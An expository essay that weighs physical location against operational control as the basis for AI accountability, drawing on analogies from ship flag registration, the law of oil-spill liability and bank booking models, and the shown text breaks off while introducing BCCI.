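# Physical Location versus Operational Control as the Basis for AI Accountability

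## Who runs an AI system, and where it sits

Accountability for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that some person or company has to answer for what the system does. Most law identifies that person or company through a physical location. A factory or a bank branch is in one country, the people in charge usually work there or nearby, and local courts and inspectors can reach both. The people in charge of an AI system, however, can easily be in a different country from the machines it runs on. One company can train a system in one country, another can alter it in a second, and it can run on machines in a third for customers in a fourth. Lawmakers then have to decide whether legal duties should depend on where the machines are or on who runs the system.

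The problem of separating location from control is older than computing. Shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience, in countries with which they have little or no other connection. Banks record trades in a booking centre, an office or subsidiary whose accounts show the trade whether or not anyone there manages it. Separating an AI system's location from the people who control it requires moving much less.

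### From training to use

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. In the most expensive stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model, and a program adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers may own or rent the chips. Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic operations, and the counts are so large that they are written as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

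Modifying a model means changing those numbers afterwards. The usual method, fine-tuning, continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of radiological images. A company that does this to a model someone else made is a downstream modifier. Its share of the work varies, and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a case where it was large. Cursor, an American maker of programming software, started from Kimi K2.5, a model of about 1.04 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had published. It continued the pre-training on data that consisted mostly of code, then ran large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model earns rewards for good solutions to programming tasks. A Cursor vice-president said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the finished model came from Moonshot's original, according to eWeek's *Cursor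 AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Before customers can use a trained or fine-tuned model, someone has to load a copy of its weights onto chips in a data centre, keep the chips running and connect them to the internet. The host is a company that owns or runs a data centre where someone else's AI system runs. Customers reach the model through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets their own software send it questions. The model is usually part of a larger AI system that includes parts such as a chat window, web access and filters that block harmful requests. A different company may have added these parts.

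At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K2.5 takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Chips and power stations are much harder to move, so companies send the file and rent the machines. The United States restricts exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and in mid-November 2026 The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were using such chips remotely by renting capacity in data centres abroad. Many of them do the heavy computing of training abroad and run the finished model at home, according to industry sources cited in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Malaysia is a favourite site, and *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) reported that American and Chinese technology giants are both investing billions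 of dollars in data centres there. In the state of Johor alone, contracted capacity rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to more than 2.3 gigawatts, according to 华尔街见闻.

### Running, modifying and stopping

Operational control is the power to run, modify, or stop an AI system. Different parties can hold these powers, and who holds them depends a good deal on whether the developer has published the weights.

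The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and normally holds all three powers. Customers send questions and get answers. If something goes wrong, the developer can block an account, repair the model for every customer at once, or withdraw it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the developer's controls as gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release. Some developers also sell a limited power to modify, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. The customer fine-tunes its own version through the API, and the weights stay where they were. The customer then helps shape how the model behaves, but the developer can still switch it off.

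An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Once the weights are published, anyone with enough chips can run and modify the model, and the developer loses most of its power to stop it. Download sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already on other people's machines. Fixes work only where downstream companies choose to install them. A licence may let the developer sue a company that breaks its terms, but it does not let the developer switch off the company's copy.

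Before release, the developer still controls everything and can use that time to test the model for safety. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, first let vetted security partners test its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings and published the full weights only after the safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Z.AI.

Hosts have narrower power, whether the weights are open or closed. A host can cut off a customer's machines without knowing anything about the model on them, but it rarely has a say in how the model behaves, and the customer may be able to move the weights to another data centre.

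Which of these companies is "the operator" depends on whom a given rule holds answerable for the system. Each law defines that role itself, often using a different term. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has two main roles. A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of professional work.

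### Four tests a law can use

A state needs some link to a company before it can impose duties on it. Much depends on which link the legislator picks.

A **location test** applies a rule because a thing (a server, a ship's registration, a booked trade) is in a certain country. It appeals to legislators because the thing is easy to find and the state can send officers there. A data centre is a large building that uses a lot of electricity, although an officer at the gate cannot tell which models are running inside. The test's weakness is that the thing can be moved abroad or located there from the start. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies get around AI rules, cites a warning that heavy British regulation would push hosting companies to move their servers abroad. It also cites lawyers in Italy and South Korea who said that, in their own practice, they had no leverage over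 websites hosted in the United States.

A **headquarters test** looks to where a company or its ultimate parent has its head office. A legislator would choose it because the state can reach the company's directors and bank accounts at home even when the machines are elsewhere. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies ran 48% of them by investment value. Another research group estimates that 54% of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. Location alone would therefore give the United States a claim over 54% of capacity, and adding the foreign sites run by American companies would raise that to about 76% (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). This estimate is rough because it uses investment as a proxy for computing capacity, and thin public data on Chinese sites may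 inflate the American share. Companies from the country where the site is located ran only 11% of the projects by value, as far as the researchers could confirm.

An **effects test** applies a rule because the system is sold, used or does harm in a country. It protects residents against distant sellers, who can avoid it only by giving up the market. California's AI laws work this way, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). One of them covers systems that are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly users, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act also covers foreign companies whose systems' output is meant for use in the EU. Its drafters wrote in the preamble that this was to stop companies from avoiding the law by setting up elsewhere. Such rules may be hard to enforce against a company with no office, staff or money in the country.

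A **control test** applies to whoever in fact decides how an AI system is run, wherever the system is. It places the duty on someone who can change the outcome, and moving servers or paperwork does not shift it. But control is harder to prove than location, because it depends on contracts, passwords and company structures that outsiders do not see. Richardson and colleagues knew the country of every project in their data but could not identify who ran 53% of them. That figure probably overstates the difficulty for a regulator, because regulators can demand documents while the researchers had only public sources, and because some of the projects were still plans. Even so, basic facts about a model can stay hidden for a while. Cursor did not mention Moonshot's model when it launched Composer 2, and confirmed the model's origin only after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation.

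Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) face the same choice in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* when they consider which country's law an AI system should be built to obey. Their options are the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is, and where the people it affects are. All of these depend on location, whereas a control test first identifies a person or company and then looks for a court that has jurisdiction over them.

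States need not agree on one test for authority over an AI system, so the country where the data centre stands, the country where the operating company has its head office and the country where the users live may all claim it at once. Richardson and colleagues distinguish such claims from actual control. Whether a state that claims authority can compel access to data or restrict the use of the machines depends on its powers of enforcement, its agreements with other states and the company's cooperation.

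### What naming an operator is for

The right test also depends on why anyone wants to name an operator. The three purposes require different qualities in the person named.

Liability determines who pays for harm after it has happened, so the payer need not be able to control the AI system. For liability to work, the victim must be able to find the payer, sue it in an accessible court and collect.

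The duty to open books and systems to an audit has to fall on someone who holds what the inspector needs to see. For an open-weight system, Tse and colleagues want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. Querying a model from outside gives only a lower bound on how badly it can behave, and someone downstream may have changed the weights. A host can seldom explain a model's behaviour, but it may have useful records of who used how much computing power and when.

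Shutdown authority is the legal power to order that a system be stopped, restricted or withdrawn. Such an order achieves little if the company that receives it cannot carry it out, and speed matters far more for a shutdown than for a damages claim. A rule might therefore sensibly make one company pay for the harm a system causes and order another to switch it off.

### Four companies in four countries

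In a hypothetical case, Company A, in the United States, trains a model with 6×10^25 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, in Singapore, downloads them, modifies the model with a further 4×10^24 operations, one-fifteenth of the computation A used, and rents servers from Company C in Malaysia to run it. Company D, in Germany, sells the resulting service to hospitals. A doctor's question goes to the data centre in Malaysia, and the answer is sent back from there.

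| Company | Country | Part in the system | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | United States | Trains the model and publishes the weights | Its own copies and its future releases |
| B | Singapore | Modifies the model and runs the new version | The modified version, wherever B runs it |
| C | Malaysia | Owns the data centre and rents out servers | Anything on its own machines |
| D | Germany | Sells the system to hospitals | Its own sales and its customers' access |

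Suppose the system gives a hospital dangerous advice about a dose. The flaw may have been in A's weights, because a modified model inherits the defects of the original. B may also have introduced it unintentionally when it changed the model. Tse and colleagues point to research in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. D may have sold the system for a task it could not do.

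The tests also lead to different countries and companies. A location test leads to Malaysia and to C, which probably knows the least about the model. A headquarters test gives a different country for each company, and an effects test gives the country where the hospitals are. A control test leads to B because it runs and modifies the system, but C and D can each stop part of it. An inspector can download A's weights from anywhere, but needs B's help to see the modified weights unless B has published them.

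The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear who should be held accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes, but nobody in the hospital case intended harm.

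## Ships registered in one country and run from another

Merchant ships spend much of their time outside any country's territory, so the law of the sea gives every ship a nationality. The state that registers a ship is its flag state, and that state's laws on safety, labour and pollution apply on board wherever the ship sails. Registration is a location test because the flag depends only on which country's register lists the ship. The owner, managers and crew may all be somewhere else. Most lawyers now see the rule as a way to decide which state has authority on board. Some once explained it by treating ships as floating pieces of the flag state's territory. A similar fiction is behind data embassies, which are servers that a few states keep abroad under their own law.

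### Open registries

Many states used to register only ships that their own citizens or companies owned, but an open registry accepts almost anyone's ship. The owner usually sets up a company to hold the ship, pays a registration fee and meets a few conditions, such as a limit on the ship's age. *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* (Vuillemey, 2020), a study of how shipping groups arrange their ownership, gives the example of a Greek group whose ship can be legally Liberian even though it has no Liberian crew or finance and never calls at a Liberian port.

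The registry itself may also be abroad. According to Vuillemey, American companies run the registers of Liberia and the Marshall Islands for those governments. *Why governments are turning up the heat on flag states*, an editorial in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, complained that registry offices tend to be in big shipping centres, far from the capitals of the states whose flags they grant. Classification societies, private bodies that survey ships for a fee, do much of the technical checking.

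Owners choose open registries for lower taxes, cheaper crews, lighter rules and, in some registries, secrecy about who owns the ship. Some have done so to avoid a particular law. In the 1920s, American-owned passenger ships flew the Panamanian flag so they could serve alcohol during Prohibition, according to *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI. Before the United States entered the Second World War, American owners used the same flag to supply European allies through war zones closed to American-flagged ships.

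Vuillemey's data suggest that saving money is a large part of the motive. He followed 1,715 large merchant ships that went out of service between 2000 and 2019, month by month over their whole lives. Owners were more likely to move a ship to a flag of convenience when freight rates were low. A company also became more likely to reflag its other ships in the three months after it lost a ship at sea, an unexpected strain on its finances. Flags of convenience accounted for 19.6% of the world's container shipping tonnage in 1980 and 82.3% in 2019.

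At the start of 2025, 70% of the world fleet's carrying capacity sailed under the flag of a country other than the owner's, according to *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025) from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade agency. The share was 88% for Greek owners, 84% for Japanese owners and 61% for Chinese owners. By number of ships, the worldwide share was only a little over half, because small coastal vessels mostly stay on the home register. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL, gives a lower figure than UNCTAD's 70% because it counts only the ten largest open registries, and not every foreign flag is an open registry.

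At the start of 2026 Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together registered about 44% of world shipping capacity, going by the tonnages in UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Ships also change flags quickly. Panama's fleet shrank by 15% in the first eight months of 2026 as owners moved ships to other registries, while Liberia's grew by 8.7%, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Lead As World's Top Ship Registry* (2026).

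An open registry can be well run. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' association, rates flag states on 19 criteria, including port inspection results and treaty ratification. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reported that the five largest open registries each had at most one negative mark. However, shipowners have an interest in that result, and ratifying a treaty is easier than enforcing it. Vuillemey associates flags of convenience with older ships that are more likely to sink. Both findings can be true, because his figures group well-run registries with bad ones.

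### The "genuine link"

Article 91 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for granting nationality to ships, but "there must exist a genuine link" between the state and the ship. The convention does not define this link or specify the consequence of its absence. Article 94 requires the flag state to effectively exercise jurisdiction and control over its ships in administrative, technical and social matters. Its duties include keeping a register of ships, having qualified surveyors inspect them, making sure that masters and officers are competent, following generally accepted international safety rules and holding inquiries into serious accidents.

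The obvious reading of the link between a ship and its flag state is ownership or management, so that a state could register only ships whose owners or managers it could reach. In 1960 the International Court of Justice advised that Liberia and Panama counted among the "largest ship-owning nations" for seats on an international maritime safety committee, because the proper measure was registered tonnage rather than ownership. In 1986 a UN conference adopted a separate treaty requiring a real share of owners or crew from the flag state, but too few states ratified it for it to take effect.

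The leading case began in October 1997, when Guinean officers arrested the M/V Saiga, a small tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. The ship flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines. Its owner was a company in Cyprus, its manager was in Scotland, its charterer was in Switzerland and its crew was Ukrainian. When Saint Vincent brought a claim before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because Saint Vincent had no authority over the owner or operator and so could not perform a flag state's duties.

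In M/V Saiga (No. 2), decided in 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the required genuine link between a ship and its flag state exists to make flag states carry out their duties better. It does not give other states a ground for contesting a registration. The tribunal relied partly on drafting history. A 1956 draft had tied the link to recognition by other states, but the 1958 conference that adopted the Convention on the High Seas deleted those words. The tribunal also relied on Article 94(6) of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a state that sees signs of poor control may report them to the flag state, which must then investigate. Guinea, which had arrested the ship, was ordered to pay about $2.1 million in compensation.

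Guinea-Bissau raised a similar objection after arresting the Virginia G, a Panamanian-flagged tanker in the same trade. In 2014 the tribunal held that a genuine link is not a precondition for granting a flag. Once a ship is registered, the flag state must control it, and the tribunal was satisfied that Panama did so. A registration can therefore be valid even if the flag state neglects the ship. Other states may complain of the neglect, but they may not treat the ship as stateless.

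The tribunal had a practical reason to be cautious, since most of the world's tonnage would be open to challenge if any coastal state could reject a flag by pointing to a foreign owner. It also treated the Saiga, its cargo and everyone involved in running it as one unit, which a control test would have split among four or five countries. Saint Vincent could therefore claim for the whole unit, regardless of anyone's nationality.

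### Audits: the company that runs the ship

Safety regulators acted before the meaning of the genuine link was settled. In 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The official inquiry blamed the crew but also found serious faults in management ashore. In 1993 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which became compulsory in stages from 1998. The code's duties fall on a body called "the Company".

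The Company is the shipowner, or any other organisation or person, such as a manager or bareboat charterer, that has taken over responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to accept all the duties under the Code. A bareboat charterer rents a ship without a crew and runs it as its own. The duties follow operational control, but they leave the owner only when another party accepts them. The owner must then report that party's name and details to the flag state, so regulators seldom have to work out from contracts who runs a ship.

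The Company needs a Document of Compliance, which the flag state, or a classification society acting for it, issues after auditing the Company's safety system ashore. Each ship needs its own Safety Management Certificate, which the auditors issue after checking that the crew follows that system on board. Both last up to five years, with yearly checks on the Company and at least one intermediate check on the ship. If the Company loses its document, the ships that depend on it should also lose their certificates, so a failure in the office can idle ships wherever they are.

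The Company must also name a designated person ashore who has direct access to the highest level of management. That person monitors safety on each ship and ensures it gets enough money and support from the office. Because the rule creates a known channel between each ship and senior management, directors find it harder to claim that nobody told them about a fault.

The scheme makes the flag state responsible for the audits, but a flag state that sells registrations has a reason not to drive customers away with strict audits. It may also have delegated them to a classification society that the Company pays. Port state control is a second check. When a foreign ship enters a port, local inspectors may board it, examine its certificates and condition, and detain it if it falls seriously short of international standards. The port state has this authority because the ship is in its port, and the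 ship has to come into port to earn money.

Ports in a region divide the work of inspecting visiting ships. Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding (Paris MoU), each member inspects a share of the ships and gives the others its results. Vuillemey counted 26 European countries and Canada as members in 2020. In the early 2020s the members carried out roughly 15,000 to 17,000 inspections a year, and about one in 25 ended with the ship being detained.

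Since 2011 the Paris MoU has used a risk score to choose which ships to inspect. The score combines the ship's type and age, its record of faults and detentions over the past 36 months, and the records of its flag, its classification society and its ISM Company. High-risk ships are due for inspection every five to six months, and low-risk ships every two to three years. The flag's record is its place on a white, grey or black list, based on its ships' inspections and detentions. The Company's record covers every ship it manages, whatever the flag, and a fault in safety management counts five times as much as an ordinary one.

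The Company's record is the hardest part of the score to escape by changing flags. An owner who moves a ship from a blacklisted flag to a whitelisted one immediately improves the flag's part of the score, but the Company's record stays the same. To escape that record, the owner has to hire a different manager or set up a new one, which must then pass its own audit. An AI regulator could likewise score companies on the record of all the systems they run, but it would need a reliable way to learn which systems those are.

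Port inspection works only on ships that come to port, and only after the flag state has regulated them badly. RUSI stresses that the regional schemes cannot forbid a registry to issue flags or stop an expelled ship from registering elsewhere. Inspectors may also look no further than their own task. In June 2020 American customs officers found 573 pounds of cocaine on a Bahamas-flagged ferry, the Kydon, and another 492 pounds on the same route a few weeks later. According to Tono's *Flags of Convenience Part Two*, the authorities never publicly pursued the ship or its nominal owner. Tono proposes a global register that would link each ship's permanent IMO number to its ultimate owners. Ports could refuse entry to ships not on it.

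Software is beginning to complicate the Company's place too. Bouyayachen observes in *Is the Captain a Code?* that Article 94 assumes a master on board through whom the flag state can enforce its rules, while automated navigation and remote monitoring now shape more of what ships do. Bouyayachen proposes reading the genuine link as the flag state's capacity to supervise and audit that software, so a flag state could not excuse itself because the servers were in a third country. This reading suits the tribunal's purpose for the link, which was effective control. It would demand a lot of registries that already leave hull and engine inspections to private firms, and no court has adopted it.

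### Liability: the name on the register

Governments chose almost the opposite rule for oil spills. The Torrey Canyon, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Its owner was a Bermudan company, an American oil company had it on a long lease, and BP had chartered it for the voyage. To bring its claim to court, the British government arrested the Lake Palourde, a sister ship with the same owner, when it called at Singapore. Two years later, governments adopted the International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage, which a 1992 protocol replaced.

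The convention places liability on the person registered as the ship's owner. Liability is strict, so victims need not prove fault, and there are few exceptions, such as an act of war. The owner of a tanker carrying more than 2,000 tonnes of oil as cargo must have insurance, and victims may claim directly against the insurer. In return, the owner can normally limit liability to an amount based on the ship's size. A fund financed by oil importers pays further compensation up to a second limit.

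The treaty also shields the people who run the ship. Victims may not claim pollution damages from the manager, the operator or any charterer unless that party caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. The drafters chose this rule, which they call channelling, because searching for the true controller among managers and charterers in several countries would have delayed payment and required each of them to insure against the same spill. A similar wish to give victims someone within reach to claim from shaped the EU's new product liability rules for foreign manufacturers.

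States extended liability beyond the registered owner for spills of ships' own fuel. The 2001 convention on bunker oil spills counts the registered owner, bareboat charterer, manager and operator as "shipowner", and victims can claim against any of them. But only the registered owner has to carry insurance, because strict liability with compulsory insurance needs one party who can be identified with certainty, and victims can find that party's name in the register at no cost.

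The Erika, a 24-year-old Maltese-flagged tanker, tested the system when it broke in two off Brittany on 12 December 1999. It was carrying about 31,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil and spilled some 20,000 tonnes, which fouled around 400 kilometres of coast.

| Party | Part in the voyage | Outcome in the French courts |
|---|---|---|
| Tevere Shipping, Malta | Registered owner | Liable under the convention, up to a limit |
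| Giuseppe Savarese, an Italian in London | Controlled the owning company | Convicted |
| Panship, Italy | Managed the ship | Its head, Antonio Pollara, convicted |
| RINA, Italy | Classification society that certified the ship | Convicted |
| Total's subsidiary, Panama | Chartered the ship for the voyage | Not convicted |
| Total, France | Parent company; approved the ship for use | Convicted and liable for damages |

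The owner's liability was limited to less than €13 million. With the fund's money, the treaties made about €185 million available, but claims exceeded that. French prosecutors meanwhile brought criminal charges under a 1983 pollution law that used a control test. It covered not only the owner but anyone who, in law or in fact, had the power to control or direct the ship's management or movement. Total's Panamanian subsidiary had chartered the ship, but the parent company had vetted it. The courts held that this vetting gave the parent such a power and that the parent had used it carelessly.

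In 2010 the Paris appeal court upheld Total's conviction but excused the company from paying civil damages. It treated Total as the ship's real charterer, and the convention shields charterers unless they are reckless. The court found Total careless but not reckless. In September 2012 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, decided that Total had been reckless and made it share liability for damages of about €200 million. The ruling gave the victims a solvent company to collect from, but it came nearly 13 years after the spill.

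The Erika judgments were only partly the victory for control over paperwork that they are sometimes said to be. The registered owner's insurer and the fund paid claimants without proof of fault while the criminal case was still running. Applying the control test added compensation and put blame on a company that had helped choose the ship, but this depended on a French criminal law, a wreck off the French coast and a defendant with its head office in Paris.

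Shipowners have structured their companies around the rule that the registered owner pays. Vuillemey found that in 2020 almost 90% of registered owners worldwide were subsidiaries holding a single ship. He distinguishes these from the beneficial owner, who ultimately profits from the ship, and the operator, who may be a third party. If a one-ship company causes more damage than it can pay for, claimants normally cannot recover the rest from its parent or arrest the parent's other ships. A British claimant today might be unable to arrest a sister ship like the Lake Palourde, because it would have a different legal owner. South African law addresses this with its own control test, which lets claimants arrest an "associated ship" if the same person controls both owning companies.

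Ships are also cheaper to finance and sell when each has its own company, so the pattern alone does not prove that owners want to escape liability. Vuillemey offers better evidence. Owners were more likely to separate legal from ultimate ownership for old ships, large ships and single-hull tankers, all of which can make damage costlier or more likely. Ships were also significantly more likely to move to a new subsidiary in the three months after port authorities detained them, an event that alerts owners to possible claims. Compulsory insurance weakens the effect for oil spills, but not for harm outside such schemes.

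Owners use the same device at the end of a ship's life, when the hull becomes dangerous waste. Some sell the old ship to an intermediary, who changes its flag for one last voyage to a beach in South Asia, where workers break it up in poor conditions. Vuillemey calls these "last-voyage flags". They were almost unknown in the early 2000s, but 55.2% of the ships that reached the end of their lives in 2019 had one. European law gives owners another reason to change flags, because its strict recycling rules have applied only to ships under EU flags. None of the 43 yards the EU had approved by 2025 was in South Asia, according to UNCTAD's 2025 review. But most of the rise in last-voyage flags came before those rules, so they cannot be the main cause.

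Naming the registered owner also works only if its insurance is real. RUSI describes Ro Marine, a sham insurer based in Norway that offered oil tankers cover it had no money to back. If a ship with such cover spilled its cargo, the coastal state could bear much of the cost, no matter whom the register named as owner.

### Stopping a ship

A state can stop a ship without the cooperation of its owner or the Company. Port inspectors can detain a ship with serious defects until it is repaired, and the cost of lost trade soon makes whoever controls the ship come forward. EU ports may also refuse entry to a ship after repeated detentions, and the rule is stricter for ships whose flags have poor records. A creditor can ask a court to arrest a ship as security for a debt. In each case the state acts on the ship itself and leaves the companies to settle who pays to free it.

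Detaining a ship works because it can be in only one port at a time. Seizing a rack of servers stops an AI model only if no copy is running elsewhere.

On the high seas, only the flag state may normally exercise jurisdiction over a ship, and ships that never enter an unfriendly port can avoid inspection. The "shadow fleet" of old tankers that carry sanctioned Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan oil relies on this. When a registry expels such a ship, the owner registers it under another flag, sometimes within days. Liberia struck off tankers of the Russian state company Sovcomflot, and they soon joined Gabon's register, which was run by a private firm in the United Arab Emirates. Panama removed more than 650 ships between 2019 and 2025, according to RUSI, but smaller registries picked up the business. According to UNCTAD's 2025 figures, the tonnage under Barbados's flag tripled in a single year.

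Some owners do not register their ships, and instead forge papers or claim the flag of a state that has no record of the ship. RUSI cites the maritime data company Windward, which found that nearly 40% of Iranian-linked tankers were using false flags. A false flag lets an owner avoid dealing with registries, but the ship loses the protection of a real flag. Under Article 110 of the Convention, warships may stop and board a ship without nationality on the high seas, and it has no flag state to object.

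In April 2025 Estonia detained the Kiwala, a tanker flying the flag of Djibouti. Djibouti had no record of the ship, so Estonia treated it as stateless. It later went back to sea, and in late September French forces boarded the ship, by then named Boracay, off Saint-Nazaire. Kravets's *Your Papers, Please* lists nine names for the tanker, including Varuna, Odysseus, Pushpa and most recently Phoenix. The two boardings interrupted its voyages but did not take it out of service, because Estonia and France each acted against the ship and not against whoever kept renaming it.

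Governments went further in 2026. In January American forces seized the tanker Bella 1 in the North Atlantic after a long pursuit. American officials regarded it as stateless, although during the chase its crew had painted a Russian flag on the hull and Russia had registered it as the Marinera. The French navy boarded the Grinch in the Mediterranean the same month on suspicion of flying a false flag. British forces later boarded a shadow-fleet tanker, pictured in The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*, which describes false flagging as still spreading. The Maritime Executive's *CREA* report, on findings by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, describes Europe's tougher approach as working. Detentions may well deter some owners while others find new ways to evade sanctions, and neither finding shows how much oil goes unshipped.

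### Refusing to recognise a flag

False flags are easier to deal with than valid registrations from states that take money for their flags and ignore what the ships do. After Saiga, such a registration seems to bind all other states. Some international lawyers argue that it should not. They reason that a flag state has exclusive authority because it undertakes to keep order on its ships, so a state that knowingly shelters ships engaged in illegal operations has declined that task and cannot insist that others stay away. Other states could then recognize the registration but not the flag state's exclusive authority, and could act against the ship themselves.

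On this view, the test is whether the flag state is willing to oversee its ships. The Marshall Islands is tiny but runs a respected register, so a small state can be capable of oversight. Supporters read *Saiga* as a ruling on whether a registration is valid, which leaves open what other states owe the flag state. They also argue that the 1958 delegates deleted the words about recognition to protect each state's freedom to register ships, and did not decide that other states must tolerate neglect. They think a state should first report its evidence to the flag state, talk to its diplomats and ask it to remove the ship from its register.

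The judgment is the first objection to the new argument, because the tribunal found no legal basis for Guinea's refusal to recognise the Saiga's flag and treated a report to the flag state as the remedy for poor control. The older precedents also fit the argument poorly. Britain authorised the seizure of armed Greek merchant ships in 1826, and France refused to recognise a Swiss flag in 1854, but both acted because the flag state was supposedly unable to control its ships, not because it was unwilling. Unwillingness is also hard to prove, since a government that has leased its register to a foreign firm may not know which ships are on it. The Cook Islands, whose register took in around 50 ageing tankers in 2024, expected only about NZ$66,000 a year from it.

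If each navy could decide which flag states were unwilling, governments would also be tempted to abuse that power by judging their rivals unwilling. Most of the world's trade relies on states accepting each other's flags without inquiry. The reply is the stronger reading of current law. The case for changing the law is stronger where the evidence is overwhelming, reports have gone unanswered and a spill would reach another country's coast.

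Russia has begun to close off both routes. It is expanding its register and using its flag to shield ships, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia Expedites Vessel Registrations as EU Cracks Down on Shadow Fleet*. It had already sent a fighter jet to escort the tanker Jaguar in 2025. A Russian company's tanker under the Russian flag has a clear genuine link to Russia. Its controller would be easy to find, but the state with authority over that controller would be the one protecting the ship.

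## Banks that book trades in one country and manage them from another

Large banks are groups of many companies, and each trade belongs to the company that records it in its accounts, even if nobody there understands it. A German client may sign a contract with a group's Frankfurt subsidiary while a trader in London sets the price, manages the risk and decides when to close the trade. This is like registering a ship abroad, but easier, because moving a trade takes only a contract and an accounting entry. Supervisors have debated since the 1970s which country should supervise these trades. A very large fraud and Britain's departure from the EU strongly influenced their current rules.

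### One swap in two sets of accounts

Suppose a German manufacturer has a €100 million loan at a floating interest rate, which rises and falls with the market. To make its interest cost predictable for the next ten years, it buys an interest-rate swap from the Frankfurt subsidiary of an American bank. The two parties to a swap exchange interest payments on an agreed sum without exchanging the sum itself. The manufacturer will pay the subsidiary a fixed 3.00% a year on €100 million, and the subsidiary will pay the manufacturer the floating rate, which offsets the interest on the loan.

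Frankfurt now loses money if rates rise, since it would pay out more and still receive 3%. It removes this risk by making a mirror trade with the group's London company at the same moment. Frankfurt pays London a fixed 2.98% and receives the floating rate. London manages interest-rate risk for the whole group and finds an outside dealer who accepts 2.95% and pays the floating rate in return. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, calls this back-to-back booking. Its *Supervisory expectations on booking models* (2018) uses the term for any arrangement in which a company passes a risk to another party, which then hedges it in the market.

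In a year when the floating rate averages 2%, the manufacturer owes €3 million and receives €2 million, so it pays Frankfurt the difference, €1 million. Frankfurt pays London €980,000, and London pays the dealer €950,000. Frankfurt keeps €20,000 and London keeps €30,000. A different floating rate would leave both margins the same, because the floating payments cancel at each step.

| | Frankfurt subsidiary | London company |
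|---|---|---|
| Contract with the manufacturer | Yes, and normally the only company it can sue | None |
| Interest-rate risk | None, as long as London pays | Takes it on and hedges it |
| Yearly profit before costs | €20,000 | €30,000 |
| Supervisor | ECB | Bank of England |
| What that supervisor sees | Two matching trades and an exposure to London | An internal trade and a hedge, but no manufacturer |

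The Federal Reserve, which supervises the American parent, sees the trades in a third way. The group's combined accounts leave out the trade between Frankfurt and London and show only the trades with the manufacturer and the outside dealer.

Frankfurt's position is safe only while London can meet its side of the mirror trade. Suppose that after one year the fixed rate on a nine-year swap has risen to 4%. The manufacturer still pays 3%, which saves it €1 million a year for nine years. Discounted at 4%, those savings are worth about €7.4 million, which Frankfurt owes the manufacturer. London owes Frankfurt about €7.6 million on the mirror trade, which covers that debt. If London fails that day, Frankfurt still owes the manufacturer and has lost its protection against further rises. Another percentage point would cost it nearly €7 million. Collateral from London might cover most of the existing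 claim, but Frankfurt would still need a new hedge, and it may not employ a trader who has ever arranged one.

Banks also use remote booking, in which a trader employed by one company enters a trade directly in another company's accounts. The London trader would enter the manufacturer's swap in Frankfurt's books, so Frankfurt would carry the risk from the start while an employee of the London company managed it.

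### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) separated an entire bank's legal home from its management. Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded it in 1972. Its two main banking companies were registered in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but did little business in either place, according to a minister's account in Hansard (1992), the record of British parliamentary debates. The Luxembourg company had 47 branches in 13 countries, and the Cayman company had 63 branches in 28. Other subsidiaries and affiliates ran another 255 offices. Abedi and his senior managers ran the business from London.

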